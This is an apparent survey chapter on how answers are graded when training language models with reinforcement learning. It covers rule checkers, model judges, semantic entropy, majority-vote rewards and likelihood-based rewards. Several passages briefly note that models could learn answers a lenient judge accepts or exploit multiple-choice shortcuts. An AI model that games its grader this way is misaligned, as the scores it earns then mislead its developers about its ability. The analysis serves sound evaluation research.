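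The examples in VerifierBench show why a grader needs to read the question. In one, the reference answer is 2√2, the response ends with √8, and the response is labeled correct. If the question had asked the model to simplify √8, the same response would have been wrong, because Liu and colleagues reject unsimplified answers to simplification problems. A symbolic checker that compares only the two expressions would accept the response in both cases. The largest CompassVerifier still did worst on mathematics, scoring 84.1% compared with 95.1% on knowledge questions.

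Liu and colleagues also used different graders to train the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics problems:

| Grader that set the reward | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.7% | 34.1% |
| Math-Verify | 8.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 19.6% | 81.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 21.2% | 82.2% |

This is good evidence for model judges because Math-Verify did the final scoring in every row, so a lenient judge can't have inflated the results. But the researchers had removed all training problems with integer answers, which rules handle best. The special training also made little difference to the outcome. Its main benefit was that a 7-billion-parameter model could replace a 32-billion-parameter one.

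### Beyond mathematics

More importantly, model judges could let reinforcement learning use questions from almost any subject, as long as they have reference answers. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested this on ExamQA, a collection of Chinese college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options and translated the questions into English. One question quotes the philosopher Laozi on how the sage knows without travelling, and the reference answer is that his view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". It would be hard to write an alias list that covered the many ways to word that answer correctly.

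Su and colleagues built their judge without human labels. While a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model graded its four responses to each. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these 160,000 verdicts. They contrast this with earlier reward models, such as the one for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That reward model covered only mathematics and needed about 800,000 examples.

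Their judge can also give a soft reward, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how sure it is. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write. Write *p*₁ for the probability of the verdict "correct" and *p*₀ for that of "incorrect". The reward is

$$r = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

If the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.6 and "incorrect" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the reward is 0.75. A binary reward would be 1 or 0. The judge sees only the last line of the response, where the model being graded has to state its answer.

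The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with GRPO, the algorithm from DeepSeekMath, on exam questions and on school mathematics with long, untidy reference answers.

| Reward | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 22.6% | 58.9% |
| 7B judge, binary | 25.0% | 64.8% |
| 7B judge, soft | 30.3% | 64.0% |

Soft rewards helped on the exam questions but not on mathematics, where the judge usually gave rewards near 0 or 1. In a sample of 3,000 mathematics responses, only 266 received a reward between 0.1 and 0.9.

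Part of the benefit on exam questions may come from breaking ties. If a binary judge rejects all four responses in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from them. Soft rewards of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04 produce an update. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the last response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only one judged correct. This helps if the small differences in the judge's scores are informative, but otherwise it amplifies noise.

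Rewards from an untrained judge can make a model less accurate. When Su and colleagues used soft rewards from a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm, the trained model's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 15.0% to 10.9%. They suggest that small models often give correct answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right.

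As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy with the trained judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with exact match fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. If this holds more widely, adding free-form questions lowers accuracy unless the grader can recognize when differently worded answers mean the same thing. However, plain exact match is about the weakest rule anyone would use, and accuracy might have fallen less with a checker that normalized answers better.

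Su and colleagues also appear to have scored the exam answers with the same 72-billion-parameter model they used to train their judge. That model was a decent scorer, agreeing with people on 93% of 500 verdicts, but some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that it tends to accept. On outside benchmarks, models trained with the judge's soft rewards beat those trained with exact match by only 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points on general questions. I think the evidence seems to show that this training helps beyond mathematics, but how much it helps is much less certain.

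### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Critics worry that a judge will grade by what it learned in training instead of by the reference. Suppose someone mistypes the reference for Einstein's birth year as "1878" and a model replies "1879". The answers don't match, but a judge that has learned the right year may accept the reply anyway. A judge that has learned something false may also reject a reply that matches a correct reference.

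Developers try to prevent this with firm instructions. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues tell the judge in capital letters that the standard answer is always correct and must never be questioned. The judge may still not follow the instruction, and the paper's accuracy figures don't separate this kind of mistake from others.

A better reply is that comparing two answers takes little knowledge. The smallest xVerify model has half a billion parameters, too few to hold the answers to many of the questions it graded, yet it came within a point of GPT-4o overall. It did worse on mathematics, scoring 91.9% to GPT-4o's 94.8%. BEM, when given only the two answers, agreed with the raters 89.3% of the time on one system's answers, compared with 90.7% when it was also given the question. Without the question, a judge has much less basis for deciding which answer is correct. But it also can't tell when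 "secondary school" means the same as "secondary school teachers", so withholding the question is too crude for most uses.

Developers can also limit how much of the response they give the judge. A full response contains an argument for its answer, which might lead a judge already inclined toward that answer to accept it. Su and colleagues avoid this by giving their judge only the last line, which works only if the model puts its answer there.

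A judge that must accept the reference can misgrade answers when the reference is wrong. Liu and colleagues' annotators marked cases as invalid if the reference was cut off or had the wrong number of parts, even though the prompt forbids the judge from questioning the reference. Correcting references before grading seems better than hoping that a judge will overrule only the bad ones.

### When a model grades its own answers

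The other common objection is that the same false information that leads a model to give a wrong answer will lead it to approve that answer. Iwase and colleagues' results for P(True) suggest that this is a problem when the model has no reference answer. With a reference, the model only has to detect that "1878" and "1879" differ, which it can do without having learned when Einstein was born.

A language model judge could still be too lenient toward answers in its own style. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges give higher ratings to models from their own family, and they trained xVerify on five families of base models to check that the method didn't depend on one. Many of those findings concern ratings of quality, which are more subjective than a comparison of two short answers. Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 grade its close relative DeepSeek-R1 along with other companies'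 models, and R1 scored below GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is mildly reassuring, but with only one judge they couldn't tell whether R1's score was a few points too high.

A judge that shares the model's blind spots may be easier to exploit in training, but a judge can also fit one family of models too closely to be useful for another. Su and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from a Qwen model's responses, to train DeepSeek-Math-7B on school mathematics. DeepSeek-Math-7B then scored 40.6% with soft rewards and 23.1% with binary ones, compared with 49.3% with exact match. It scored just under 50% with the 72-billion-parameter judge, so the small judge probably caused the lower scores. The small judge may have learned how Qwen models phrase their last line as well as how to compare answers. If so, developers would need to retest a small judge whenever they change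 the model it grades.

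## The case for comparing a model's answers with one another

Rule checkers and model judges both need a reference answer, and for many questions nobody has written one. Some researchers therefore compare a model's answers with each other and treat agreement as a sign that the model is right. They reason that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned when Einstein was born should give the same year every time, while a model that is guessing will probably give several.

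In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. They call such wrong answers confabulations because they are also arbitrary, in that a different random seed could have produced another answer.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Counting disagreements only makes sense if "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a score called semantic entropy that groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Farquhar and colleagues refined it a year later. The procedure goes like this:

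1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten.
2. The program puts the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. It compares the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster, and tests whether each of the two answers follows from the other, given the question.
4. If both directions hold, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts a new one. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until every answer has a cluster.
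5. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, or simply counts them.
6. It computes the entropy of the resulting shares.

The two-way test in step 3 is called bidirectional entailment. The test must include the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues ran the test with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. So this approach usually needs a model judge too, but the judge compares two samples instead of a sample and a reference.

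Step 4 is greedy, meaning that the program never reconsiders a placement. As a result, if all ten answers mean the same thing, it compares nine pairs instead of all 45.

For step 5, write *p*(*s*|*x*) for the probability the model gives to answer *s* when asked question *x*. The probability-weighted share of cluster *C*ᵢ is the total probability of its answers, divided by the total for all the sampled answers:

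$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{s \in C_j} p(s \mid x)}$$

Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. The counting version needs only the text of the answers. If *n*ᵢ of the *N* answers fall in cluster *C*ᵢ, then

$$P(C_i) = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

Semantic entropy is the same function of the shares in both versions:

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

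The 2023 paper's estimator took a plain average of −ln *P* over the clusters instead of this weighted sum. A plain average gives a rare cluster as much influence as a common one and would turn the 0.33 into 1.20. Farquhar and colleagues switched to the weighted sum. They also averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, because otherwise an answer's probability shrinks with its length.

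Here is the counting version for ten samples:

| How the ten answers fall | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of ten | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Clusters of nine and one | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Two clusters of five | −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Five clusters of two | −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 | 1.609 |
| Ten clusters of one | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.303 |

The last row shows the highest score that ten samples can produce, however many answers the model might have given. Ten replies of "I don't know" agree perfectly, so they oddly score 0, as in the first row. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, it often declined to answer, so they added a rule that set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the replies contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

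### How well agreement predicts correctness

Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022. On trivia questions, its ten sampled answers to each question fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when its main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The gap was narrower when the model had a passage to read, with 1.27 clusters for right answers and 1.77 for wrong ones.

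Farquhar and colleagues later tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and datasets. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.698 for P(True), the model's rating of its own answer. The counting version did about as well as the weighted one. These are good results for a method that needs no reference answers, although the models were far weaker than today's and clustering mistakes also affect the scores.

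Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations, because comparing answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, where a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question. Semantic uncertainty was low, even though the model's internal activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

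### When "close enough" breaks the clusters

Dividing answers into separate clusters assumes that the comparison is consistent. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, sets out three conditions: every answer must match itself (reflexivity); if A matches B, then B must match A (symmetry); and if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C (transitivity). If all three hold, there is exactly one way to divide the answers so that those in the same cluster match and those in different clusters don't.

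Bidirectional entailment is symmetric because it tests both directions. Math-Verify has a one-sided rule for inequalities, so if a developer used it for clustering, the results would depend on which answer was treated as the reference.

Transitivity is harder to guarantee. Suppose a question asks for a city's population in millions, and the comparison treats two figures as the same if the more precise one rounds to the other. Both 3.14 and 3.06 round to 3.1, so they both match it, but they don't match each other.

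Greedy assignment then depends on the order of the samples. Say the model answers "3.14" four times, "3.1" twice and "3.06" four times:

| First sample | Resulting clusters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | All ten together | 0 |
| 3.14 | 3.14 with 3.1 (six), 3.06 (four) | 0.673 |
| 3.06 | 3.06 with 3.1 (six), 3.14 (four) | 0.673 |

The same ten answers can therefore make the model look certain or quite uncertain. Rounding every figure to one decimal place before comparing would restore transitivity, but it would separate close figures that fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 3.14 and 3.16 would fall in different clusters, while 3.06 and 3.14, which are further apart, would share one.

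Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their classifier sometimes matches answers that aren't quite equivalent, so the clusters might depend on the order in which answers are compared. They inspected the outputs and found that most cases were clear-cut. But for claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which matches two answers if at least one follows from the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, "1879" matches both "14 March 1879" and "15 March 1879", which contradict each other, so matching would not be transitive even with a perfect classifier. The strict test avoids this inconsistency, but only by separating the year from both dates.

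Liu compares every pair of answers and treats each verdict as a noisy measurement. Liu then uses spectral clustering to look for groups with many matches inside them and few between them, so a single wrong verdict no longer determines which group an answer joins. Liu proves that, if the clusters are distinct enough, the error in the entropy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of answers *n* grows. But ten answers is not many, and the method must be given the number of clusters or estimate it, even though that number is a large part of what the score is supposed to measure. The method also assumes that errors are random, so more samples won't correct a judge that matches "3.1" with both neighbours every time.

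### Keeping degrees of similarity

Another option is to skip the yes-or-no decision and record how similar each pair of answers is. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) turns these similarities into an uncertainty score. In the simplest case, the method starts with a table of similarities between 0 and 1, with 1s on the diagonal because every answer is identical to itself. Dividing the table by the number of answers gives a matrix whose diagonal sums to 1. The score is this matrix's von Neumann entropy, a measure borrowed from quantum physics. If the matrix has eigenvalues *λ*ᵢ, the score is

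$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The score is 0 when *s* is 1, as with one cluster, and 0.693 when *s* is 0, as with two equal clusters, and it changes smoothly in between. If the similarity between a full date and its year is 0.9, the score is 0.199, so a small difference in detail no longer counts as a complete disagreement.

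The kernel score generalizes semantic entropy. When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the matches form clean clusters, the non-zero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers, so the score equals the counting version of semantic entropy.

However, inconsistent matches can't go directly into the table. In the population example, entering 1 for each match and 0 for the mismatch between 3.14 and 3.06 gives a negative eigenvalue, which has no real logarithm. *Kernel Language Entropy* requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues and describes several ways to build one.

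The resulting score doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but it is still only as good as the similarities it is computed from. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe related scores that treat the answers as points in a network linked by their similarities. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies kernels to the individual tokens a model might write next instead of to whole answers.

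### Rewarding the majority answer

Agreement can also replace the reference in training. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers. The model samples 64 responses to each question. A program extracts the final answers and uses the most common one as the label, even if it has less than half the votes. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then proceeds as it would with a reference, using 32 of the 64 responses.

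Training this way raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result was close to what Zuo and colleagues got by training on the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

A model can surpass its starting majority vote, even though that vote supplies the first labels. In a test on another competition set, a smaller model's individual answers ended up scoring more than 20 points higher than its original majority vote. The program takes a new vote in every round, so the labels can improve along with the model.

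Gupta and Joshi warn that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen AIME 2024 and MATH-500 problems before, which casts doubt on any of its results on those benchmarks. But Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 and shows much less sign of having memorized it, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Why wrong labels can give right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, 37% of the majority-vote labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. The starting model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong answers differed from the label.

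Suppose the correct answer is 72 and the majority label is 68:

| Ten samples | Correct rewards |
|---|---|
| 68 twice, 72 once, seven other wrong answers | 7 of 10 |
| 68 eight times, 72 twice | 0 of 10 |

The 92% reward accuracy overstates how good the reward is. In the first row, all seven correct rewards are zeros for wrong answers, and the only response with the right answer also gets a zero. The false-rejection rate is 100% and the false-acceptance rate is 2 in 9, so J is −0.22. GRPO would give each "68" an advantage of +2.00 and every other response −0.50, including "72". When a model is usually wrong, high reward accuracy mostly means that the program rejected many wrong answers. The share of rewarded answers that were correct would be more informative. Much of the useful training signal presumably came from the questions whose labels were right.

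### Collapse in longer training

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried the majority reward on the roughly 17,000 problems released with DAPO. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at first matched, and sometimes beat, one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

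He and colleagues explain this as sharpening, in which training makes the model's favourite answer ever more likely. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and let *β* be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized the reward for this answer, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With *β* = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real training step moves it in the same direction, but less far. The formula is the same for right and wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and wins a larger share of the next vote.

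The gain on AIME 2024 is compatible with the later collapse because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and He and colleagues found that small datasets avoided collapse, apparently because training on them changes the model's behaviour only locally. Majority rewards therefore look useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but a poor replacement for reference answers in large-scale training. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that no formal account yet exists of when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

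Average accuracy can also hide a loss of ability. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lin, Kuai and colleagues in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve but stops producing the rare correct answers it used to give on others.

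Most proposed fixes make the reward depend less on a simple majority vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information, since a narrow win produces the same label as a unanimous one. EMPO, a method that He and colleagues describe, rewards each answer with its cluster's share of the samples, so answers in clusters of five, three and two earn 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only if the consensus is strong, and otherwise relies more on ruling out unlikely answers.

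None of these methods can correct a model that is consistently wrong. That takes outside evidence, though the evidence doesn't have to be very good. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. It gave extra votes to answers that passed a check with an external tool. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, but training with the weighted votes still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that failed the check made the results worse.

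### When the comparison changes the winner

A vote also depends on which answers the program counts as the same. In Zuo and colleagues' pseudocode, two extracted answers are equal only if they are identical. Suppose the correct answer is one half and a model replies "1/2" three times, "0.5" three times and "2" four times. A string comparison splits the correct answers, so "2" wins and all ten replies get the wrong reward. A numerical comparison counts six votes for one half, so every reply is rewarded correctly.

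Merging different answers can also make a wrong answer win the vote. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model answers "12" four times, "1.5" three times, and "15" three times. A normalizer that deletes punctuation turns "1.5" into "15", so "15" wins by six votes to four. In the population example, whether 3.14 or 3.06 gets the majority depends only on the order of the samples.

A single wrong match can do more damage in a majority vote than in a comparison with a reference, because it can change the label and reverse the verdicts on a whole group. An error in comparing an answer with a reference affects only that answer's verdict, though GRPO then shifts the advantages of the others. Majority rewards therefore work best where answers are easy to compare. He and colleagues note that these rewards suit mathematics, but that many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes.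 Semantic clustering could extend voting to ordinary sentences, but a clustering mistake could then decide which answer the model learns to give.

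## The case for avoiding the equivalence decision

Grading with rules, judges or clustering requires deciding whether two answers match. Some researchers prefer to design the task or the reward so that this decision isn't needed. One option is to restrict the answers a model can give. Another is to let the model reason freely and then reward it according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer, without grading the answer it wrote.

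### Restricting the answers

DAPO avoids the equivalence decision simply, by restricting answers to integers. Suppose the answer to a problem is 3 + 2√5. A developer can state that the answer has the form *a* + *b*√*c* and ask for *a* + *b* + *c*. The reference answer becomes 10, which even exact match can grade. However, the new question reveals the answer's form, and a model that wrongly gets 2 + 3√5 also replies "10" and earns the reward. Few answers outside mathematics can be converted to integers.

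Multiple choice works in any subject, but the options can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on examples it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
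|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and has ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, which may have made the right one easier to spot. In a question about bacterial cells, the correct option is much longer than the others. In one about the entropy of an expanding gas, the correct option is "0" and the other nine all have the unit J/K.

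Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% from the options alone, and a model that can also read the question may not use the shortcut, so these figures don't show that models normally get 41% on MMLU-Pro by guessing from the options. But reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions would reward the shortcut whenever the model found it, so this format could also have errors that a model learns to exploit.

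Options also help a model that does read the question. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually work out an answer first, and if it isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one. On a free-form question, a model has no list of options to show it that its first answer is wrong.

To measure the effect on grades, the researchers used hard problems from the MATH benchmark, which exist in both formats. They treated Math-Verify's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B's free-form answers as the truth and measured how well other methods agreed with them, using Scott's π:

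$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance, so a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
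| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors from multiple choice were false acceptances. Part of the gap between multiple choice and the judges comes from how they were compared, because the judges graded the same responses as Math-Verify, while multiple choice made the model answer again. Still, a very small judge with a reference answer did far better than a very large judge without one.

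Two researchers on Chandak and colleagues' team graded ordinary-language answers by hand. Recent model judges that were given a reference answer agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But the team first had to discard more than half of the questions, because many relied on the multiple-choice options to show what kind of answer the writer wanted, and others had several right answers. Law, history and psychology lost many questions this way, so multiple choice is still useful in those subjects. The team also didn't test whether a model could fool the judges, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard.

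### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, leave the answer format free but never grade the answer. Their method, VeriFree, works like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program cuts the response where the final answer would start and inserts the reference there.
3. It runs the model once over this text to get the probability that the model would have written the reference at that point.
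4. It uses this probability as the reward.

Suppose that, after reasoning about Einstein, the model would write "1879" with probability 0.6, "1878" with 0.3 and "1897" with 0.1. Under exact match, the program draws one answer, so the reward is 1 six times out of ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree skips the draw and gives a reward of 0.6.

To see that this holds in general, write *x* for the question, *z* for the reasoning, *y* for the answer and *y*\* for the reference. The exact-match reward is 1 if *y* = *y*\* and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, given the reasoning, is

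$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

because every term in the sum is zero except the one for the reference. The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward. Averaging over all the reasoning the model might write gives the same objective for both methods.

VeriFree's estimate of that objective is less noisy. In the Einstein example, the exact-match reward has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 even when the reasoning stays the same, while VeriFree's reward doesn't vary at all. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for the training updates. Let *G*ₑ be the update from one response under exact match and *G*ᵥ the update under VeriFree. Since *G*ᵥ is the average of *G*ₑ over the possible answers, the law of total variance gives

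$$\mathrm{Var}(G_e) = \mathrm{Var}(G_v) + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}(G_e \mid z)\right]$$

The last term is the noise from drawing an answer. It can't be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never the larger of the two.

Each VeriFree update makes the reasoning more likely, and the reference answer more likely to follow it, in proportion to the reward. If a model concludes that seven apples are left when the right answer is six, two related methods, JEPO and LaTRO, would still train it at full strength to write "6" after that reasoning. VeriFree would barely do so, because "6" is improbable after such reasoning and the reward is therefore small. When Zhou and colleagues tried JEPO on their general training data, the model's reasoning shrank until almost none was left.

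Training with VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a model judge raised it to 65.9%. The two methods finished within half a point of each other for two smaller models. VeriFree therefore did about as well as a judge and needed less memory and computation, although the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters.

### When several wordings are right

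The derivation assumes that only one string is correct. One of Zhou and colleagues' own training questions breaks this assumption. It asks what type of object astronomers use the period-luminosity relation for, and the reference is "cepheid variable stars", but the model answered "Cepheid variables". The reward should reflect the total probability of all the correct answers,

$$\sum_{y \equiv y^*} \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

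where ≡ means "is equivalent to". VeriFree counts only one term of this sum. Suppose good reasoning gives "Cepheid variables" a probability of 0.85 and "cepheid variable stars" 0.05, while poor reasoning gives the reference wording 0.20 and a wrong answer 0.80. The good reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and the poor reasoning only 20%, but their rewards are 0.05 and 0.20.

Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the false acceptances of model judges for the false rejections of exact match. The harm depends on whether the reference wording's share of the probability given to correct answers varies between responses to the same question. If that share is always about a tenth, every reward for the question shrinks by the same factor and the responses keep their order. Training also teaches the model to use the reference's wording, so the problem may fade if the references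 have a consistent style.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the missing wordings hurt training. They collected answers to 12,000 mathematics problems from a trained model, kept those that Math-Verify accepted, and added them as extra references. A small model trained on the longer lists did only slightly better on four mathematics benchmarks. This is mildly reassuring, but a mathematical answer has far fewer common forms than, say, an exam answer about Laozi. The experiment also needed a rule checker to find the equivalent answers.

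The reward also shrinks as references get longer, because the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a six-token reference gets a reward of 0.26 and a 20-token one gets 0.01. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model learns nothing from this reward if the reference has almost no probability at the start of training. Zhou and colleagues kept only references of fewer than seven tokens for their main experiments, though VeriFree still did well when they added longer ones.

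### RLPR and the average token

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. For a reference of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. If the reward is the mean, one unexpected synonym therefore can't reduce it to almost nothing.

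But the mean no longer equals the expected exact-match reward, and it can be high after wrong reasoning. For example, the reference "He was born in 1879" has five tokens if each word counts as one. If the reasoning points to 1878, the first four tokens might still have probabilities near 1 and the year a probability near 0, so the mean is about 0.8. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues subtract the reference's score without any reasoning and replace negative results with zero. If the year has a probability of 0.3 without reasoning, that baseline is 0.86. The reward is then 0 for reasoning that points to 1878 and 0.14 for reasoning that makes 1879 certain.

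Averaging made a big difference in training. On TheoremQA, a set of science problems, the trained model scored 55.4% with the mean and 33.5% with the likelihood of the whole reference. Removing the baseline lowered the score by 2.7 points.

Yu and colleagues also tested how well the score separates right responses from wrong ones. They sampled eight responses to each question and had people mark them, then kept 50 general and 50 mathematics questions that had both right and wrong responses. They calculated the AUROC within each question. On general questions, the mean token probability reached about 0.90, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 0.61 for a rule checker and 0.69 for a trained model judge. On mathematics, the rule checker already scored 0.95 and the judge 0.92.

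The gap on general questions is large, but the setup favours RLPR. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals (1 + *J*)/2, so the judge's 0.69 corresponds to a *J* of 0.38. A graded score can rank two responses that an accept-or-reject grader would leave tied, but a judge with soft rewards could do the same. The judge was small and struggled with complex responses, and Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that better judges were available. Fifty questions is a small sample.

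One weakness of RLPR is that its reward ignores the answer the model wrote. If the reasoning leads to 1879 but the model mistakenly writes "1878", RLPR substitutes the reference answer, "1879", before scoring the reasoning. The update then reinforces the whole response, including the wrong answer. VeriFree avoids this by training only on the reasoning and the reference answer.

### Giving paraphrases credit

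Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, do use the model's own answer. They ask how likely the model is to give the reference after the kind of reasoning that leads to answer *a*. With *M* sampled pieces of reasoning *z*ⱼ, the reward is

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid x, z_j)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid x, z_j)}$$

In one of their examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Reasoning that leads to "No" will often also lead to "Quantum physics is not deterministic", so the longer answer should get a similar reward.

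But near misses can also come from similar reasoning. For a counting problem with the answer 14, the reward was 0.752 for "14", 0.313 for "13" and almost zero for "94". Xiao and colleagues present this as useful partial credit, but 13 is wrong. They also prove that the average reward equals the probability of writing the reference exactly. So the method distributes credit differently, but the average reward still leaves out the probability of paraphrases.

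Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that methods like RLPR make a model stick too closely to the reference's wording. They had DeepSeek-V3 reword the references, and a model trained with RLPR gave the reworded versions less probability than one trained with DARL. DARL adds a bonus when the model's answer scores somewhat lower than the reference but within a set margin, on the assumption that the two probably agree. This still decides equivalence, using a probability threshold, and a wrong answer can fall within the margin. Across six reasoning benchmarks, DARL averaged 51.3% with a Qwen model, compared with 50.0% for RLPR. With a Llama model, the difference was 0.1 points.

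### The grader returns at evaluation

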